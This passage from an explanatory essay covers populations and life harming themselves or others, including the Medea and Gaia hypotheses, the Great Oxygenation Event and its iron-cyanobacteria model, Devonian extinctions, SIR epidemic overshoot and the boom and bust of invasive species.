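*The Medea Hypothesis* (Ward, 2009) extends this pessimism to all life on Earth. Peter Ward, a palaeontologist, argues that the ability to evolve, which many people credit for life's success, also makes life suicidal. He named the idea after Medea, the mother in Greek myth who killed her own children. It was an answer to the Gaia hypothesis, which James Lovelock introduced in the 1970s. The Gaia hypothesis holds that life and its surroundings together keep the Earth habitable, even as the Sun slowly brightens and meteorites occasionally hit.

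According to Ward, life caused all but one of the mass extinctions. Scientific American's *What if the only thing life has to fear is life itself?* reports how he thinks most of them happened. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, which warms the poles until they are no longer much colder than the tropics. The oceans stop mixing, and only their top layer keeps its oxygen. Bacteria that live without oxygen then multiply and give off hydrogen sulphide, which poisons other organisms and destroys the ozone layer.

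Even if this account is right, it describes a different process from the one in the *Paenibacillus* experiment. Volcanoes start it, and the bacteria that make the hydrogen sulphide thrive while the gas suffocates other species. Ward can describe this as "life killing itself off" only by treating all life as one population.

It isn't obvious how a self-regulating planet, as the Gaia hypothesis describes, could arise, because natural selection works on many competing individuals and there is only one Earth. Lenton, Daines and colleagues argue in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* that persistence can partly explain it. Suppose a new kind of organism upsets the climate so badly that many species die out. The survivors form a new community, which may upset the climate again or happen to keep it steady. Stable arrangements last longer, so the planet spends most of its time in them. They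 call this sequential selection. The longer life survives, the more time it also has to acquire further stabilising feedbacks. *A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) applies the same reasoning to Ward's evidence, treating past catastrophes as interruptions between stable periods that grow longer over time.

This reply shows that catastrophes in the Earth's past don't refute Gaia, but not that Gaia is true, since most of the support for Gaia comes from computer models. Lenton and colleagues leave open whether these mechanisms have mattered much on Earth. They also note that people could only have appeared on a planet where life had lasted, so its survival here is weak evidence that life usually lasts.

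Sequential selection may keep a planet habitable for a very long time without protecting most of its inhabitants, because it reaches stable arrangements through extinctions. In Greenhouse World, a model that Lenton and colleagues describe, organisms alter the global temperature and new species arrive from time to time. Communities typically lose one or more species before they stabilize, and a newcomer can destabilize them again. The model world usually regains its stability 10 to 30 times before an invader sets off a runaway change that kills everything.

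### From the flask to open environments

The evidence for what caused the collapse is far stronger in the *Paenibacillus* experiment than on St. Matthew Island. The researchers could change the phosphate or the sugar while keeping everything else the same, and there was no severe winter as another possible cause. They showed that a population can poison itself to extinction with no predator, competitor or outside shock.

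How often this happens in nature is much less certain. Shaking the tube exposed every cell to the acid made by all the others. In soil, water may carry acid away, other microbes may feed on it, and bacteria from a neighbouring grain can recolonise a patch where everything has died. But Ratzke and colleagues point out that their bacteria reached densities found in real soil, and that soil can absorb slightly less acid than their basic liquid. The bacteria also killed themselves when fed starch instead of glucose, and at 22°C. These results make it plausible that some patches of soil bacteria kill themselves, but the researchers did not observe it in soil.

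Open environments can also change what evolves. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* models soil microbes that release enzymes to break down food, which nearby microbes can also use. In a single isolated site with a large population, selection always acts against making the enzymes, until too few remain and the population dies out. Lenton and colleagues describe a different model, in which many flasks exchange some of their contents. Communities that improve their own flask become denser and spread into the others, so conditions improve on average.

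That protection depends on separation, and some parts of the environment have very little of it. Lenton and colleagues point out that certain global conditions are so well mixed that the whole world is in effect one flask. A gas that builds up in the atmosphere eventually reaches almost everywhere, as the oxygen from cyanobacteria did.

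## The Great Oxygenation Event: waste that harmed others

Oxygen entered the atmosphere as a waste gas. Photosynthesis uses sunlight and a supply of electrons to turn carbon dioxide into sugar. Many photosynthetic bacteria take these electrons from dissolved iron, hydrogen or hydrogen sulphide. Cyanobacteria evolved a way to take them from water, which is far more plentiful, and release the leftover oxygen. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up permanently in the air, which geologists call the Great Oxygenation Event or the Great Oxidation Event.

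Most life at the time was anaerobic, meaning it lived without oxygen, and oxygen damages cells that have no defence against it. But Davín, Woodcroft and colleagues (2025), in *A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation*, infer from a comparison of bacterial genomes that the ancestor of cyanobacteria could probably use oxygen before the event, which may even have helped it evolve the ability to produce the gas. So cyanobacteria, unlike the soil bacteria that died in their own acid, could go on growing in their own waste.

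### Evidence in the rocks

The most precise evidence comes from sulphur, which has four stable isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses). Most natural processes sort isotopes by mass, so a mineral that gains a little extra sulphur-34 gains about half as much extra sulphur-33. Rocks from before the event do not fit this pattern. In air without oxygen, strong ultraviolet light split sulphur dioxide and sorted the isotopes differently, and several separate sulphur compounds carried the unusual ratios to the sea floor. Kopp, Kirschvink and colleagues (2005) explain in *The Paleoproterozoic snowball Earth* that oxygen above about a hundred-thousandth of its present level would have oxidised these compounds and mixed their sulphur together again. The unusual ratios therefore disappear from the rocks once oxygen rises.

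Other rocks changed too. Iron stays dissolved in seawater only where there is almost no oxygen. Iron formations, the sea-floor sediments left by this dissolved iron, are common before the event and uncommon after it. Grains of pyrite and uraninite, two minerals that oxygen breaks down, occur in river sands from before the event and then disappear. Red beds, which are land sediments stained by rust, become prominent only afterwards. *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* (Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues, 2021) reviews this evidence and gives an estimate that oxygen rose from less than a hundred-thousandth of today's level to between 1 and 10 percent of it.

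*The Great Oxidation Event preceded a Paleoproterozoic "snowball Earth"* (Warke, Di Rocco and colleagues, 2020) dates the change using two drill cores from northwest Russia. The unusual sulphur ratios appear in the older sediments and are mostly absent from the younger ones. Igneous rocks of known age place the change between 2,501 and 2,434 million years ago.

In Western Australia, however, the unusual ratios come and go until after 2,310 million years ago. *Globally asynchronous sulphur isotope signals require re-definition of the Great Oxidation Event* (2018) argues from this that rocks around the world did not record the change at the same time. Erosion probably explains part of the difference, because it can wash old sulphur into new sediment. Warke and colleagues found an example in their own cores, where the old ratios reappear in a layer of glacial debris.

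### Iron and gases that absorbed the oxygen

Cyanobacteria had probably been producing oxygen for hundreds of millions of years by then. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) cites signs of temporary oxygen as early as 2.9 billion years ago and puts the delay at roughly half a billion years. During that time the planet absorbed the gas about as fast as cyanobacteria made it. Hot springs on the sea floor released dissolved iron, which reacts with oxygen and sinks as rust. Hydrogen and methane in the air also removed oxygen.

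Kopp and colleagues calculated how much iron it would take to keep oxygen out of the air. The decay of dead cells uses up most of the oxygen from photosynthesis, leaving only the part that corresponds to buried carbon. The cells' growth depends on phosphorus. With a phosphorus supply like today's and 2 percent of the dead matter buried, iron captures essentially all the leftover oxygen as long as about 50 atoms of iron reach the sea for every atom of phosphorus. With less iron, oxygen escapes into the air.

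The iron and gases were therefore a buffer, like the phosphate that absorbed acid in the soil bacteria's flasks, except that the Earth kept renewing them. A constant supply could have kept oxygen out of the air indefinitely. According to Watson, two slow changes ended this buffering. Less iron and other oxygen-absorbing material came up from the Earth's interior. Microbes also turned dead matter into methane, and some of the hydrogen in that methane escaped to space, leaving less at the planet's surface to react with oxygen. Once oxygen passed a few parts per million, it rose quickly and permanently. One proposed reason is that oxygen forms ozone, which blocks the ultraviolet light that drives the reaction between oxygen and methane.

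The air contained almost no oxygen 2.6 billion years ago, though the sea may already have had plenty of organisms that produced it.

### A model of the switch

Many explanations of the event assume that cyanobacteria were already abundant and ask why their oxygen didn't accumulate. Olejarz and colleagues think it more likely that cyanobacteria were scarce, because even today other photosynthetic bacteria outcompete them in sunlit places with no oxygen. Their model follows cyanobacteria, Y, and bacteria that need iron for photosynthesis, X, along with the amounts of iron, F, phosphate, P, and oxygen, Z. With some letters changed and a very small amount of migration left out, it looks like this:

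dX/dt = XFP − X

dY/dt = cYP − Y

dF/dt = f − F − XFP − FZ

dP/dt = p − P − XFP − YP

dZ/dt = aYP − bZ − FZ

Here *f* and *p* are the rates at which iron and phosphate enter the sea. Both kinds of bacteria need phosphate. The iron users grow at a rate *FP* per head and the cyanobacteria at a rate *cP*, and both die at a rate of 1. Cyanobacteria release *a* units of oxygen for each unit of phosphate they take up. Some of that oxygen turns iron to rust (the term *FZ*), and other chemical processes remove the rest at a rate *b*.

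Cyanobacteria need a phosphate level (P) of at least 1/c to maintain their population. The iron users need at least 1/F, where F is the iron level, so they can survive on less phosphate when iron is plentiful. If F is above c, the iron users push phosphate below 1/c and starve the cyanobacteria. If F is below c, the cyanobacteria outcompete the iron users.

When only iron users are present, there is no oxygen, and they take up iron and phosphate in equal amounts, so f − F equals p − P. At the tipping point F is c and P is 1/c. The iron users therefore keep cyanobacteria out as long as

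f − p > c − 1/c

When only cyanobacteria are present, their oxygen rusts the iron. They keep the iron users out as long as this holds F below c, which requires

a(cp − 1) > (b + c)(f − c)

As the iron supply falls, the first condition eventually fails and the second is eventually met. The outcome in between depends on which happens first. Suppose the two kinds of bacteria coexist, with F at c, and cyanobacteria take one unit of phosphate from the iron users. The iron users then leave one unit of iron unused, which helps them recover. But the cyanobacteria release a units of extra oxygen, and a fraction c/(b + c) of it reacts with iron, destroying ac/(b + c) units of iron. If that is less than one unit, the iron users recover and the two can coexist. If it is more, every gain by cyanobacteria leaves the iron users with less iron, which makes further gains easier.

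The two effects balance when b equals c(a − 1). If b is larger, the switch is gradual and a return of iron reverses it. Olejarz and colleagues describe the switch as sudden and irreversible if b is smaller.

In the worked example, a and c are both 10, so c(a − 1) is 90, and the phosphate supply p is 80. The iron supply starts at 100 and slowly falls. Each unit of phosphate transferred destroys about 0.91 units of iron when b is 100 and about 1.11 when b is 80.

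| Iron supply, f | Oxygen if b = 100 | Oxygen if b = 80, iron falling | Oxygen if b = 80, iron rising again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
| 92 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 88 | 1.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 84 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 80 | 7.3 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

*Settled oxygen levels in the model's own units, calculated from the equations without migration.*

In both cases nothing happens until the iron supply falls to 89.9. With b at 100, cyanobacteria then spread gradually and finish displacing the iron users at 82.6. With b at 80, oxygen jumps from zero to about 9 as soon as the supply drops below 89.9. Raising the supply back to 90 or 95 doesn't undo this, because of hysteresis: the iron users can return only when the supply exceeds 98.8. "Irreversible" is a little too strong for this example, although ordinary fluctuations would not reverse the change. Measuring oxygen in the air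 before the switch could not have revealed the hysteresis, because the level is zero in both cases.

These numbers are illustrative, so the model can't show which kind of switch the Earth went through. In a "sudden" switch, a tiny further fall in the iron supply brings a complete change, but how long that fall takes depends on geology. Olejarz and colleagues suggest that as the Earth's interior cooled and continents rose above the sea, less iron and more phosphate reached the oceans. They find that changes in how much oxygen each cyanobacterium produced would have mattered little while there were few cyanobacteria, unless many were arriving from lakes and rivers where they already thrived.

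### What held the cyanobacteria back

In the model, cyanobacteria do limit their own growth. Once they have taken over, their number settles at cp − 1, which is 799 in the example. That number depends on phosphate and on how fast they reproduce, not on oxygen, so it would be the same even if oxygen killed every other organism in the sea.

Before the switch, the iron-using bystanders kept cyanobacteria scarce for a time by competing with them for phosphate. Their ability to do this depended on iron, not on how much oxygen they could tolerate. When b is 80, the restraint also weakens when the iron users most need it, because they take less phosphate as their numbers fall.

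The model leaves out oxygen's toxicity, and the iron users decline only because they lose their iron. Adding toxicity would probably kill some of them sooner, leaving more phosphate for the cyanobacteria they compete with.

### A global ice age

Oxygen may also have frozen the planet, causing what geologists call a "snowball Earth". The Sun was dimmer then, and Kopp and colleagues think that methane, a strong greenhouse gas, kept the oceans from freezing. Oxygen converts methane to carbon dioxide, which warms the planet less. In South Africa, glacial deposits from the period lie among volcanic rocks that formed about 11 degrees from the equator, a sign that ice reached the tropics.

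The Earth has a natural thermostat that should counteract such cooling. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, and the weathering of rocks removes it. When the climate cools, weathering slows, so carbon dioxide builds up and warms the planet again. But this takes around a million years, and perhaps longer if much warming has been lost. Kopp and colleagues calculated that cyanobacteria could have destroyed the methane greenhouse in as little as one million years, in which case the thermostat would have been too slow to prevent the freeze. It would eventually have ended the freeze, but they estimate that enough carbon dioxide to melt the ice took at least 35 million years to accumulate.

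The order of events fits this account. In the Russian cores, the glacial layers lie 60 metres above sediments with evidence of oxygen in the air, and the matching deposits in South Africa are about 2,425 million years old. Warke and colleagues conclude that oxygen rose before the global glaciation, which rules out theories that the ice age led to the evolution of cyanobacteria. They can't say how long before, but they also favour a collapse of the methane greenhouse as the cause of the glaciation.

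Warke and colleagues point to substantial newer evidence that oxygen producers already lived in the sea well before the ice age. This weakens another part of the 2005 argument, in which Kopp and colleagues proposed that cyanobacteria had evolved only shortly before the ice age and caused it almost at once. The methane explanation doesn't need such a late origin, because the methane could have lasted until the iron and gases no longer absorbed enough oxygen to protect it.

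A frozen ocean must have been hard on cyanobacteria too. If they caused the freeze, their waste eventually harmed them, but only through the climate and only after it had changed the air for other organisms. The setback was also temporary. Kopp and colleagues think that hot springs enriched the sea with nutrients under the ice, and that cyanobacteria bloomed when the ice melted.

### A collapse at the end

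Several hundred million years later, photosynthesis seems to have fallen sharply. In *A productivity collapse to end Earth's Great Oxidation*, Hodgskiss, Crockford and colleagues (2019) examined crystals of barite, a sulphate mineral, from the Belcher Islands in subarctic Canada. They concluded that total photosynthesis on Earth fell by more than 80 percent around the end of the event, a little over 2 billion years ago.

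The method relies on a rare isotope, oxygen-17. Ozone chemistry in the upper atmosphere leaves the oxygen in the air slightly short of this isotope. Photosynthesis adds oxygen without the shortage, so more photosynthesis shrinks it. When oxygen reacts with pyrite on land, some of it ends up in sulphate, and sulphate minerals can preserve the shortage for billions of years. It averages about 0.18 parts per thousand in minerals from the event and between 0.55 and 0.78 in the Belcher crystals.

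The size of the implied crash depends on how much oxygen was in the air. If the level stayed the same, photosynthesis must have fallen more than fivefold. The researchers think it more likely that oxygen fell from between 1 and 10 percent of its modern level to between 0.1 and 1 percent. In that case, photosynthesis would have fallen about tenfold, from some 60 percent of today's rate to 6 percent. A still larger fall in oxygen would imply a nearly 200-fold drop in photosynthesis, but they doubt that life could have sustained the very high starting rate. For comparison, they estimate that photosynthesis fell more than twofold in the worst known mass extinction, at the end of the Permian period.

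The most likely cause is a shortage of phosphorus. Oxygen turns pyrite into sulphuric acid, which helps dissolve rock and release phosphorus. Newly oxygenated air may therefore have fertilised the sea with extra phosphorus until the most easily weathered rocks ran out. If so, cyanobacteria had been living partly on a limited stock, as the reindeer did on St. Matthew Island. In this case, the oxygen produced by their own growth had made the stock available.

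This remains a proposal, and researchers still dispute how high oxygen rose during the event. The date of the crash also depends on tracing the sulphate in the crystals to older beds below them, because the crystals probably formed about 90 million years later.

Even after a tenfold crash, oxygen at 0.1 percent of its modern level was still at least a hundred times as high as before the event. The cyanobacteria's decline therefore gave little relief to organisms that couldn't live with oxygen at the surface.

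### Was there a mass extinction?

There is little direct evidence that the event was a mass extinction, though popular accounts often describe it as the Earth's first. They say that oxygen poisoned most of the life that then existed, which is a reasonable guess. Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, call the evidence of mass extinction among the microbes of the time "scant". They infer that many microbes died, since oxygen harms unprotected cells and was toxic to organisms that could live only without it. They also call a mass extinction "highly likely". Toxicity alone can't support a claim that strong, because oxygen could have killed enormous numbers of cells in the places it reached without eliminating many species.

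Microbes leave few fossils, so researchers study the genes of living bacteria instead. In an early version of their work, *An evolutionary timescale for Bacteria calibrated using the Great Oxidation Event* (2023), Davín and colleagues built a family tree from 1,007 bacterial genomes. They trained a computer program to predict from a bacterium's genes whether it can grow in oxygen, and it was right more than 95 percent of the time for living species. Then they reconstructed the genes of the ancestors and ran the program on those. Of 49 major groups, 38 seem to have begun as anaerobes. The tree contains 84 switches to life with oxygen, 16 before the event and 68 after it.

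The published version reaches the same general conclusion, that most major groups began without oxygen and adapted after the event, but its claims about the early switches are more cautious. The University of Bristol's *Scientists use the Great Oxidation Event and how organisms adapted to it* reports that at least three lineages lived with oxygen before the event, the earliest nearly 900 million years before.

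The researchers dated the tree by assuming that lineages which use oxygen are probably younger than the event, except where fossils or genes indicated otherwise, so the split between before and after partly depends on that assumption. Other studies disagree about whether bacteria breathed oxygen before the event. *Noncanonical genetic markers resolve the pre-GOE emergence of aerobic bacteria* (2026), based on more than 80,000 genomes, places the first aerobic bacteria about 2.7 billion years ago. Trost, Gennis and colleagues (2025), in *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event*, argue that the enzymes bacteria use to breathe oxygen arose only after it.

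The disagreement matters for the organisms that were exposed to oxygen but did not produce it. If some bacteria did live with oxygen early on, pockets of it in the sea gave them hundreds of millions of years to evolve defences before it built up in the air. Other bacteria could then have adapted by acquiring those genes instead of evolving their own. Davín and colleagues found that genes for using oxygen often passed between distantly related bacteria.

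None of these studies can show how many lineages oxygen wiped out, because a family tree of living bacteria includes only lineages that left descendants. Davín and colleagues found that aerobic lineages branched faster than anaerobic ones for about 1.5 billion years after the event. They attribute this partly to new opportunities and partly to the extinction of early anaerobes, whose habitats shrank and broke up. The branching rates alone can't show how much each contributed.

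Many anaerobes survived by staying where oxygen didn't reach. They had plenty of room because the deep ocean remained without oxygen for more than a billion years (Lyons, Diamond and colleagues, 2021, *Oxygenation, Life, and the Planetary System during Earth's Middle History*). Anaerobes still live in mud and in the guts of animals. Anaerobes that needed both iron and sunlight were probably worse off, because cyanobacteria also released their oxygen at the sunlit surface.

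The event benefited cyanobacteria and the bacteria that evolved to use oxygen, and much later it benefited complex life. Nearly all eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, fungi and animals, need oxygen. But the first likely eukaryote fossils are about 1.7 billion years old, and large animals appeared only about 570 million years ago. A bacterium that lost its iron at the time of the event gained nothing from animals that lived 1.8 billion years later. Its prospects depended on whether it could adapt or find somewhere without oxygen. The event is easy to see as progress because people descend from organisms that benefited from it.

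### Land plants and the Devonian extinctions

Plants may have caused similar harm when they spread over the land, though this time marine life died from too little oxygen. The Late Devonian extinctions, about 372 and 359 million years ago, mainly struck marine life in the tropics. Algeo and Shen attribute these extinctions, and the Late Ordovician extinction of about 445 million years ago, to land plants.

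One hypothesis is that roots broke up rock and plants made the climate over land more humid, both of which speed up weathering. Rivers then carried more nutrients to the sea, where algae bloomed. As the algae decayed, the water lost its oxygen and animals suffocated. Much of the dead matter sank and was buried along with its carbon, which took carbon dioxide out of the air and cooled the climate.

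If this is right, it is an especially clear case of harm that doesn't slow its cause. Forests don't need coral reefs, and trees still get the same water and light when a distant sea loses its oxygen.

The timing gives the idea some support. Simple plants related to mosses spread during the Middle and Late Ordovician, and plants with internal vessels, especially seed plants, spread rapidly in the Late Devonian. Carbon isotopes show that unusually large amounts of carbon were buried during both crises. The climate had been cooling for tens of millions of years before each crisis, and both ended in brief ice ages. Volcanic eruptions large enough to cause a mass extinction usually release carbon and warm the climate.

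The evidence is weaker around the crises themselves. Algeo and Shen concede that no important new group of plants clearly appears just before a crisis, but note that the fossil record of land plants is patchy enough to hide one. Some studies of weathering around the first Devonian extinction find a strong change, while others find very little.

Other geologists blame volcanoes. Large eruptions took place in the Late Devonian in present-day Siberia and eastern Europe, and some researchers have found raised levels of mercury, which volcanoes emit, in rocks from the time of the extinctions. Algeo and Shen reply that the known eruptions were modest and poorly dated, and that mercury can come from other sources. Algeo helped develop the plant hypothesis in the 1990s, so he is not a neutral judge of it. The cooling and the buried carbon are evidence against volcanoes as the whole explanation, but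 they don't show that plants were responsible.

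## Invaders and epidemics that stop when they run out of victims

A virus can't go on spreading without people to infect. Each person who recovers and becomes immune is one fewer it can infect, so an epidemic eventually ends even if nobody tries to stop it. In that case, it ends because enough people have already caught the disease, and a simple model gives a rough idea of how many people that takes.

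### The arithmetic of an epidemic

William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the theory behind this model in 1927. Its simplest version divides a population into the fraction who can still catch the disease, S, the fraction who have it and can pass it on, I, and the fraction who have recovered and are immune, R:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β measures how easily the infection spreads and γ how quickly people recover. The ratio β/γ is the *basic reproduction number*, R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Once only a fraction S can still catch the disease, that number drops to R0 × S. Infections grow while R0 × S is above 1 and decline once S falls below 1/R0. The fraction of people who must be immune for infections to start declining, 1 − 1/R0, is the *herd immunity threshold*. If R0 is 2, the threshold is 50 percent.

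The epidemic doesn't stop at the threshold, because that is also the moment when the most people are infected. With R0 at 2, about 15 percent of the population has the disease at that point. Each of them goes on to infect slightly less than one other person, who infects somewhat fewer again, and so on. To find out where this ends, divide the second equation by the first, which gives dI/dS = −1 + 1/(R0S). It follows that S + I − ln(S)/R0 stays constant throughout the epidemic. It equals 1 at the start, when S is almost 1 and I is almost 0, and I is 0 again at the end. Writing z for the fraction of people infected over the whole epidemic, so that S ends at 1 − z, gives the final-size equation:

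z = 1 − e^(−R0z)

For an R0 of 2, z, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, is about 0.8. The number of people infected at one time starts to fall when half the population has caught the disease, and another 30 percent catch it before the epidemic ends.

| R0 | Infected when growth turns (%) | Infected by the end (%) | Overshoot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33 | 58 | 25 |
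| 2 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| 3 | 67 | 94 | 27 |
| 5 | 80 | 99 | 19 |

*Percentages of the whole population, calculated from the equations above.*

Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model*, proved that the overshoot in this model never exceeds 29.84 percent of the population. The maximum occurs when R0 is about 2.15, and such an epidemic eventually infects five people in six. A more contagious disease infects more people in total, but its overshoot is smaller because it has already infected most of them by the peak. Estimates of R0 for Ebola, SARS and the original strain of covid-19 are fairly close to 2.15.

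Nguyen and colleagues also compared the model with the first wave of covid-19 in Manaus, a Brazilian city that did little to slow it. In mid-March 2020 each infected person there was infecting about 2.3 others. At that rate, the model has 57 percent of residents infected by the peak and 86 percent by the end, an overshoot of 29 points. Antibody tests suggest that 36 percent had caught the virus when the wave peaked in late April and 66 percent had by mid-August, an overshoot of 30 points. The overshoots nearly match because both of the model's figures are about 20 points too high. People with many contacts tend to catch a disease early, and residents may have become more careful, either of which would make the peak come earlier. Nguyen and colleagues call their analysis crude, but by these estimates nearly half of the infections in the first wave came after its peak.

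With R0 at 2, the limit protects a fifth of the population from the disease, but only because the other four fifths catch it.

Much of the overshoot is avoidable. Once half the population is immune, a few remaining infections can't grow into a new wave. If people reduce their contacts enough that few are infected when immunity reaches that threshold, the epidemic ends with about 50 percent of the population having been infected instead of 80. *Upper Bounds on Overshoot in SIR Models with Nonlinear Incidence* (2023) describes overshoot as a risk both of letting a disease spread freely and of lifting restrictions too soon. In the model, if people go back to normal when only 40 percent are immune and few are infected, a second wave infects another 19 percent of the population, for a total of 59. Even restrictions lifted too soon can therefore spare a fifth of the population. A vaccine can do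 better, because it makes people immune without infecting them.

### The claim that invaders fade away

An invasive species can also run short of victims. As early as 1958, the ecologist Charles Elton wrote about invaders that boom and then collapse. Strayer and colleagues find versions of the idea in many books and articles for the general public. The journalist Fred Pearce, for example, wrote in 2015 that most introduced species quickly die out or "settle down and become model eco-citizens". Some ecologists have also called the pattern common, but they usually don't conclude that people should leave invaders alone.

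Whether an invader's collapse helps native species depends on what caused it, and there are many possible causes. Researchers most often mention natural enemies. An invader usually arrives without many of the predators, parasites and diseases that held it back at home, and it multiplies until those enemies follow it or local ones start attacking it. But more enemies don't always reduce an invader's numbers. Eurasian zebra mussels died at a rate of 46 percent a year early in their invasion of the Hudson River and at more than 99 percent a year two decades later, partly because blue crabs had begun to eat more of them. Their numbers did not fall, because enough young mussels settled each year to replace the dead.

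An invader may also spoil its own habitat. Smooth cordgrass spread in the Yangtze estuary for five years and then declined, because it trapped sediment that gradually raised its beds above the reach of the tides. In Iceland, an introduced lupin adds nitrogen to the soil, which can allow another introduced plant that needs rich soil to replace it. Inbreeding can weaken a population that began with a few individuals. Numbers can also overshoot and crash when the limit on growth takes effect after a delay, as in Hutchinson's equation. Some declines have nothing to do with the invasion. For example, a weed that thrives on newly cleared land disappears as trees grow back, as many native weeds do.

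Zebra mussels also provide the clearest case of a bust that brings no relief. In many lakes, the related quagga mussel, which spreads more slowly but competes better, arrives a few years later and displaces them. A count of zebra mussels alone in the Great Lakes would show a boom and a bust, but in much of the region this replacement vastly increased the total number of invasive mussels and their effects on the rest of the ecosystem.

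### How common busts are

Researchers usually measure a bust by comparing the highest count on record with a later low. Strayer and colleagues tested this method on simulated populations and found that it often detects busts that never happened. Suppose a population averages 100 animals for 20 years, but weather and chance make the yearly counts vary widely. If the highest count is 250 and the lowest one after it is 50, the population seems to have collapsed by 80 percent, although its average hasn't changed. Starting from the peak almost guarantees a decline. The error is smallest when the counts vary little and the real decline is severe.

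A method that looks for lasting shifts in the average did better in the simulations and rarely reported a bust in a population that wasn't declining, but it identified real busts only several years after they began. So someone who plans to leave an invader alone until it fades may have to wait several more years to find out whether it has.

Simberloff and Gibbons (2004), in *Now you See them, Now you don't!*, reviewed reported collapses of invasive populations and found them to be occasional and mostly unexplained. They called spontaneous crashes "a minor phenomenon in invasion biology". Several well-known examples may only have been low points in a repeating cycle, and in others a competitor introduced later had probably caused the crash. The giant African land snail and the Canadian pondweed *Elodea* seem to boom and decline repeatedly wherever they spread. Except for such species, they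 argue, the chance of a collapse does not justify doing nothing, and the damage may outlast the invader.

Aagaard and Lockwood (2016), whom Strayer and colleagues cite for the opposing view, concluded that severe and lasting declines may be common. They used yearly bird counts from Hawaii, Puerto Rico, Miami and Los Angeles, and defined a collapse as a fall of at least 90 percent within ten years, lasting at least three years. Of 68 populations of introduced birds, 16 met this definition, nearly a quarter, in an analysis that allowed for errors in the counts. But ten of the 16 later rose back above the threshold, at least for a while, and many of the species were escaped cage birds, which may not resemble the most harmful invaders.

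Busts look rarer in the scientific literature. *Can we trust that they will bust?* (von Schmalensee, Jarić and colleagues, 2017) found only 56 papers describing invasions that might count as boom and bust, and concluded that the pattern is rather rare, since thousands of invasive populations exist. This is weak evidence, because few of those populations have been counted for long enough to reveal a bust. The most defensible estimate overall is that a substantial minority of invaders collapse at some point in some places, though nobody can yet predict which ones.

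A stable population doesn't necessarily stay stable either. Carlsson, Jeschke and colleagues (2009), in *Long-term data on invaders*, found that American mink in Sweden followed a logistic curve from the late 1930s to the late 1970s. The population then tripled in the early 1980s and fell sharply afterwards. They attribute the surge to a collapse in fox numbers, which raised the mink's carrying capacity by leaving them more prey on land, and the decline to the foxes' recovery.

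### Predators with something else to eat

A predator that lives on a single kind of prey can't easily wipe it out, because the predator goes hungry when prey become scarce, and its decline often gives the survivors time to recover. A second source of food removes that protection.

The brown tree snake reached Guam, an island in the western Pacific, shortly after the Second World War. *The impacts of biological invasions* (Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, 2026) reports that it wiped out numerous species of birds, mammals and reptiles, which had evolved there without any similar predator. The snakes survived the loss of the birds because they also eat small lizards, which breed quickly and remained common.

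An invented island makes the mechanism easier to follow. B is the number of birds and P the number of snakes:

dB/dt = B(0.2 − 0.0005P)

Without snakes, the birds increase at a rate of 20 percent a year. Each snake catches 0.05 percent of them a year, so the bird population keeps growing as long as there are fewer than 400 snakes. But the island's lizards alone can feed 1,000 snakes. With that many, the birds decline at a rate of 30 percent a year, and a population of 10,000 falls to one after about 31 years. By then birds make up almost none of the snakes' diet, so losing them has almost no effect on the snakes.

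In this example the harm threshold is 400 snakes and the self-limit is 1,000, and neither depends on how many birds are left. Ecologists call this *apparent competition* because the lizards harm the birds as a competitor would, even if the two share no food or space. A disease that can live in a common host may wipe out a rare host in the same way.

The equation assumes that snakes catch the same share of the birds however rare the birds become. But snakes might concentrate on the more plentiful lizards, or a few birds might survive in places that snakes seldom reach. The birds might also learn or evolve to avoid the snakes, but that usually takes a long time. Haubrock and colleagues cite an analysis in which prey needed around 200 generations to develop adequate defences against a new predator, which would be 400 years for a bird with two-year generations. Most of the evidence in that analysis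 for prey failing to recognise new predators came from aquatic habitats, so the figure is only a rough guide for birds.

### After the bust: jewelfish in the Everglades

Even after an invader collapses, the native species it harmed may not recover. Few researchers have checked, because that requires a record that starts before the invader's boom and continues after its collapse. Everglades National Park in Florida has such a record because biologists began regular counts of its small fishes in 1978.

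The African jewelfish reached the park in 2000 and stayed scarce for twelve years, then its density rose 25-fold in one year. By 2016 it made up a quarter to half of the total fish weight, and by 2018 it had crashed. Flood, Loftus and Trexler (2024), in *Do community changes persist after irruptive population dynamics?*, compared the native fishes before, during and after the boom at two sites with the longest records. Six species were at least 50 percent less common during the boom than just before it. The lake chubsucker fell by 76 percent, and the eastern mosquitofish, one of the most abundant fishes in the marsh, fell by 61 percent. The spotted sunfish, which grows larger than the jewelfish and eats a wide range of food, increased by 86 percent.

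After the crash, most of the species that had declined were still as scarce at these sites as during the boom, or scarcer. The relative numbers of different fishes differed significantly from those of every period before the boom, but not from those of the boom years. The record ends in 2021, four years after the boom. Insects, snails and other invertebrates followed a similar pattern across a wider area, though the jewelfish accounted for little of the variation in their numbers.

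An earlier, more encouraging analysis of the same region found that four common native fishes had returned to the numbers expected from the water levels. The two results are partly compatible, because some species can recover while the community remains different. Water levels matter greatly in the Everglades, and the mix of fishes had changed several times before the jewelfish arrived. But Flood and colleagues allowed for how long each site had been under water, and the later change went in a different direction from most of the earlier ones. The jewelfish is therefore a likely but not certain cause.

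The study doesn't establish why the jewelfish crashed. They are still there in small numbers, as they were during their first twelve years in the park, so they could boom again. The damage may also extend to wading birds, several of which eat the small fishes that declined, but it is hard to tell because nobody has good records of what many of these birds ate before the invasion.

### Rusty crayfish in Wisconsin

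The rusty crayfish is the best evidence for optimism. People brought it to the lakes of northern Wisconsin in the 1960s, partly as fishing bait. It cut down water plants, ate snails and displaced native crayfish. *Impacts of the North American signal crayfish (Pacifastacus leniusculus) on European ecosystems*, a review that covers several crayfish species, reports that over 19 years in parts of one American lake, snails fell from more than 1,000 per square metre to fewer than five, and the diversity of water plants dropped by up to 80 percent.

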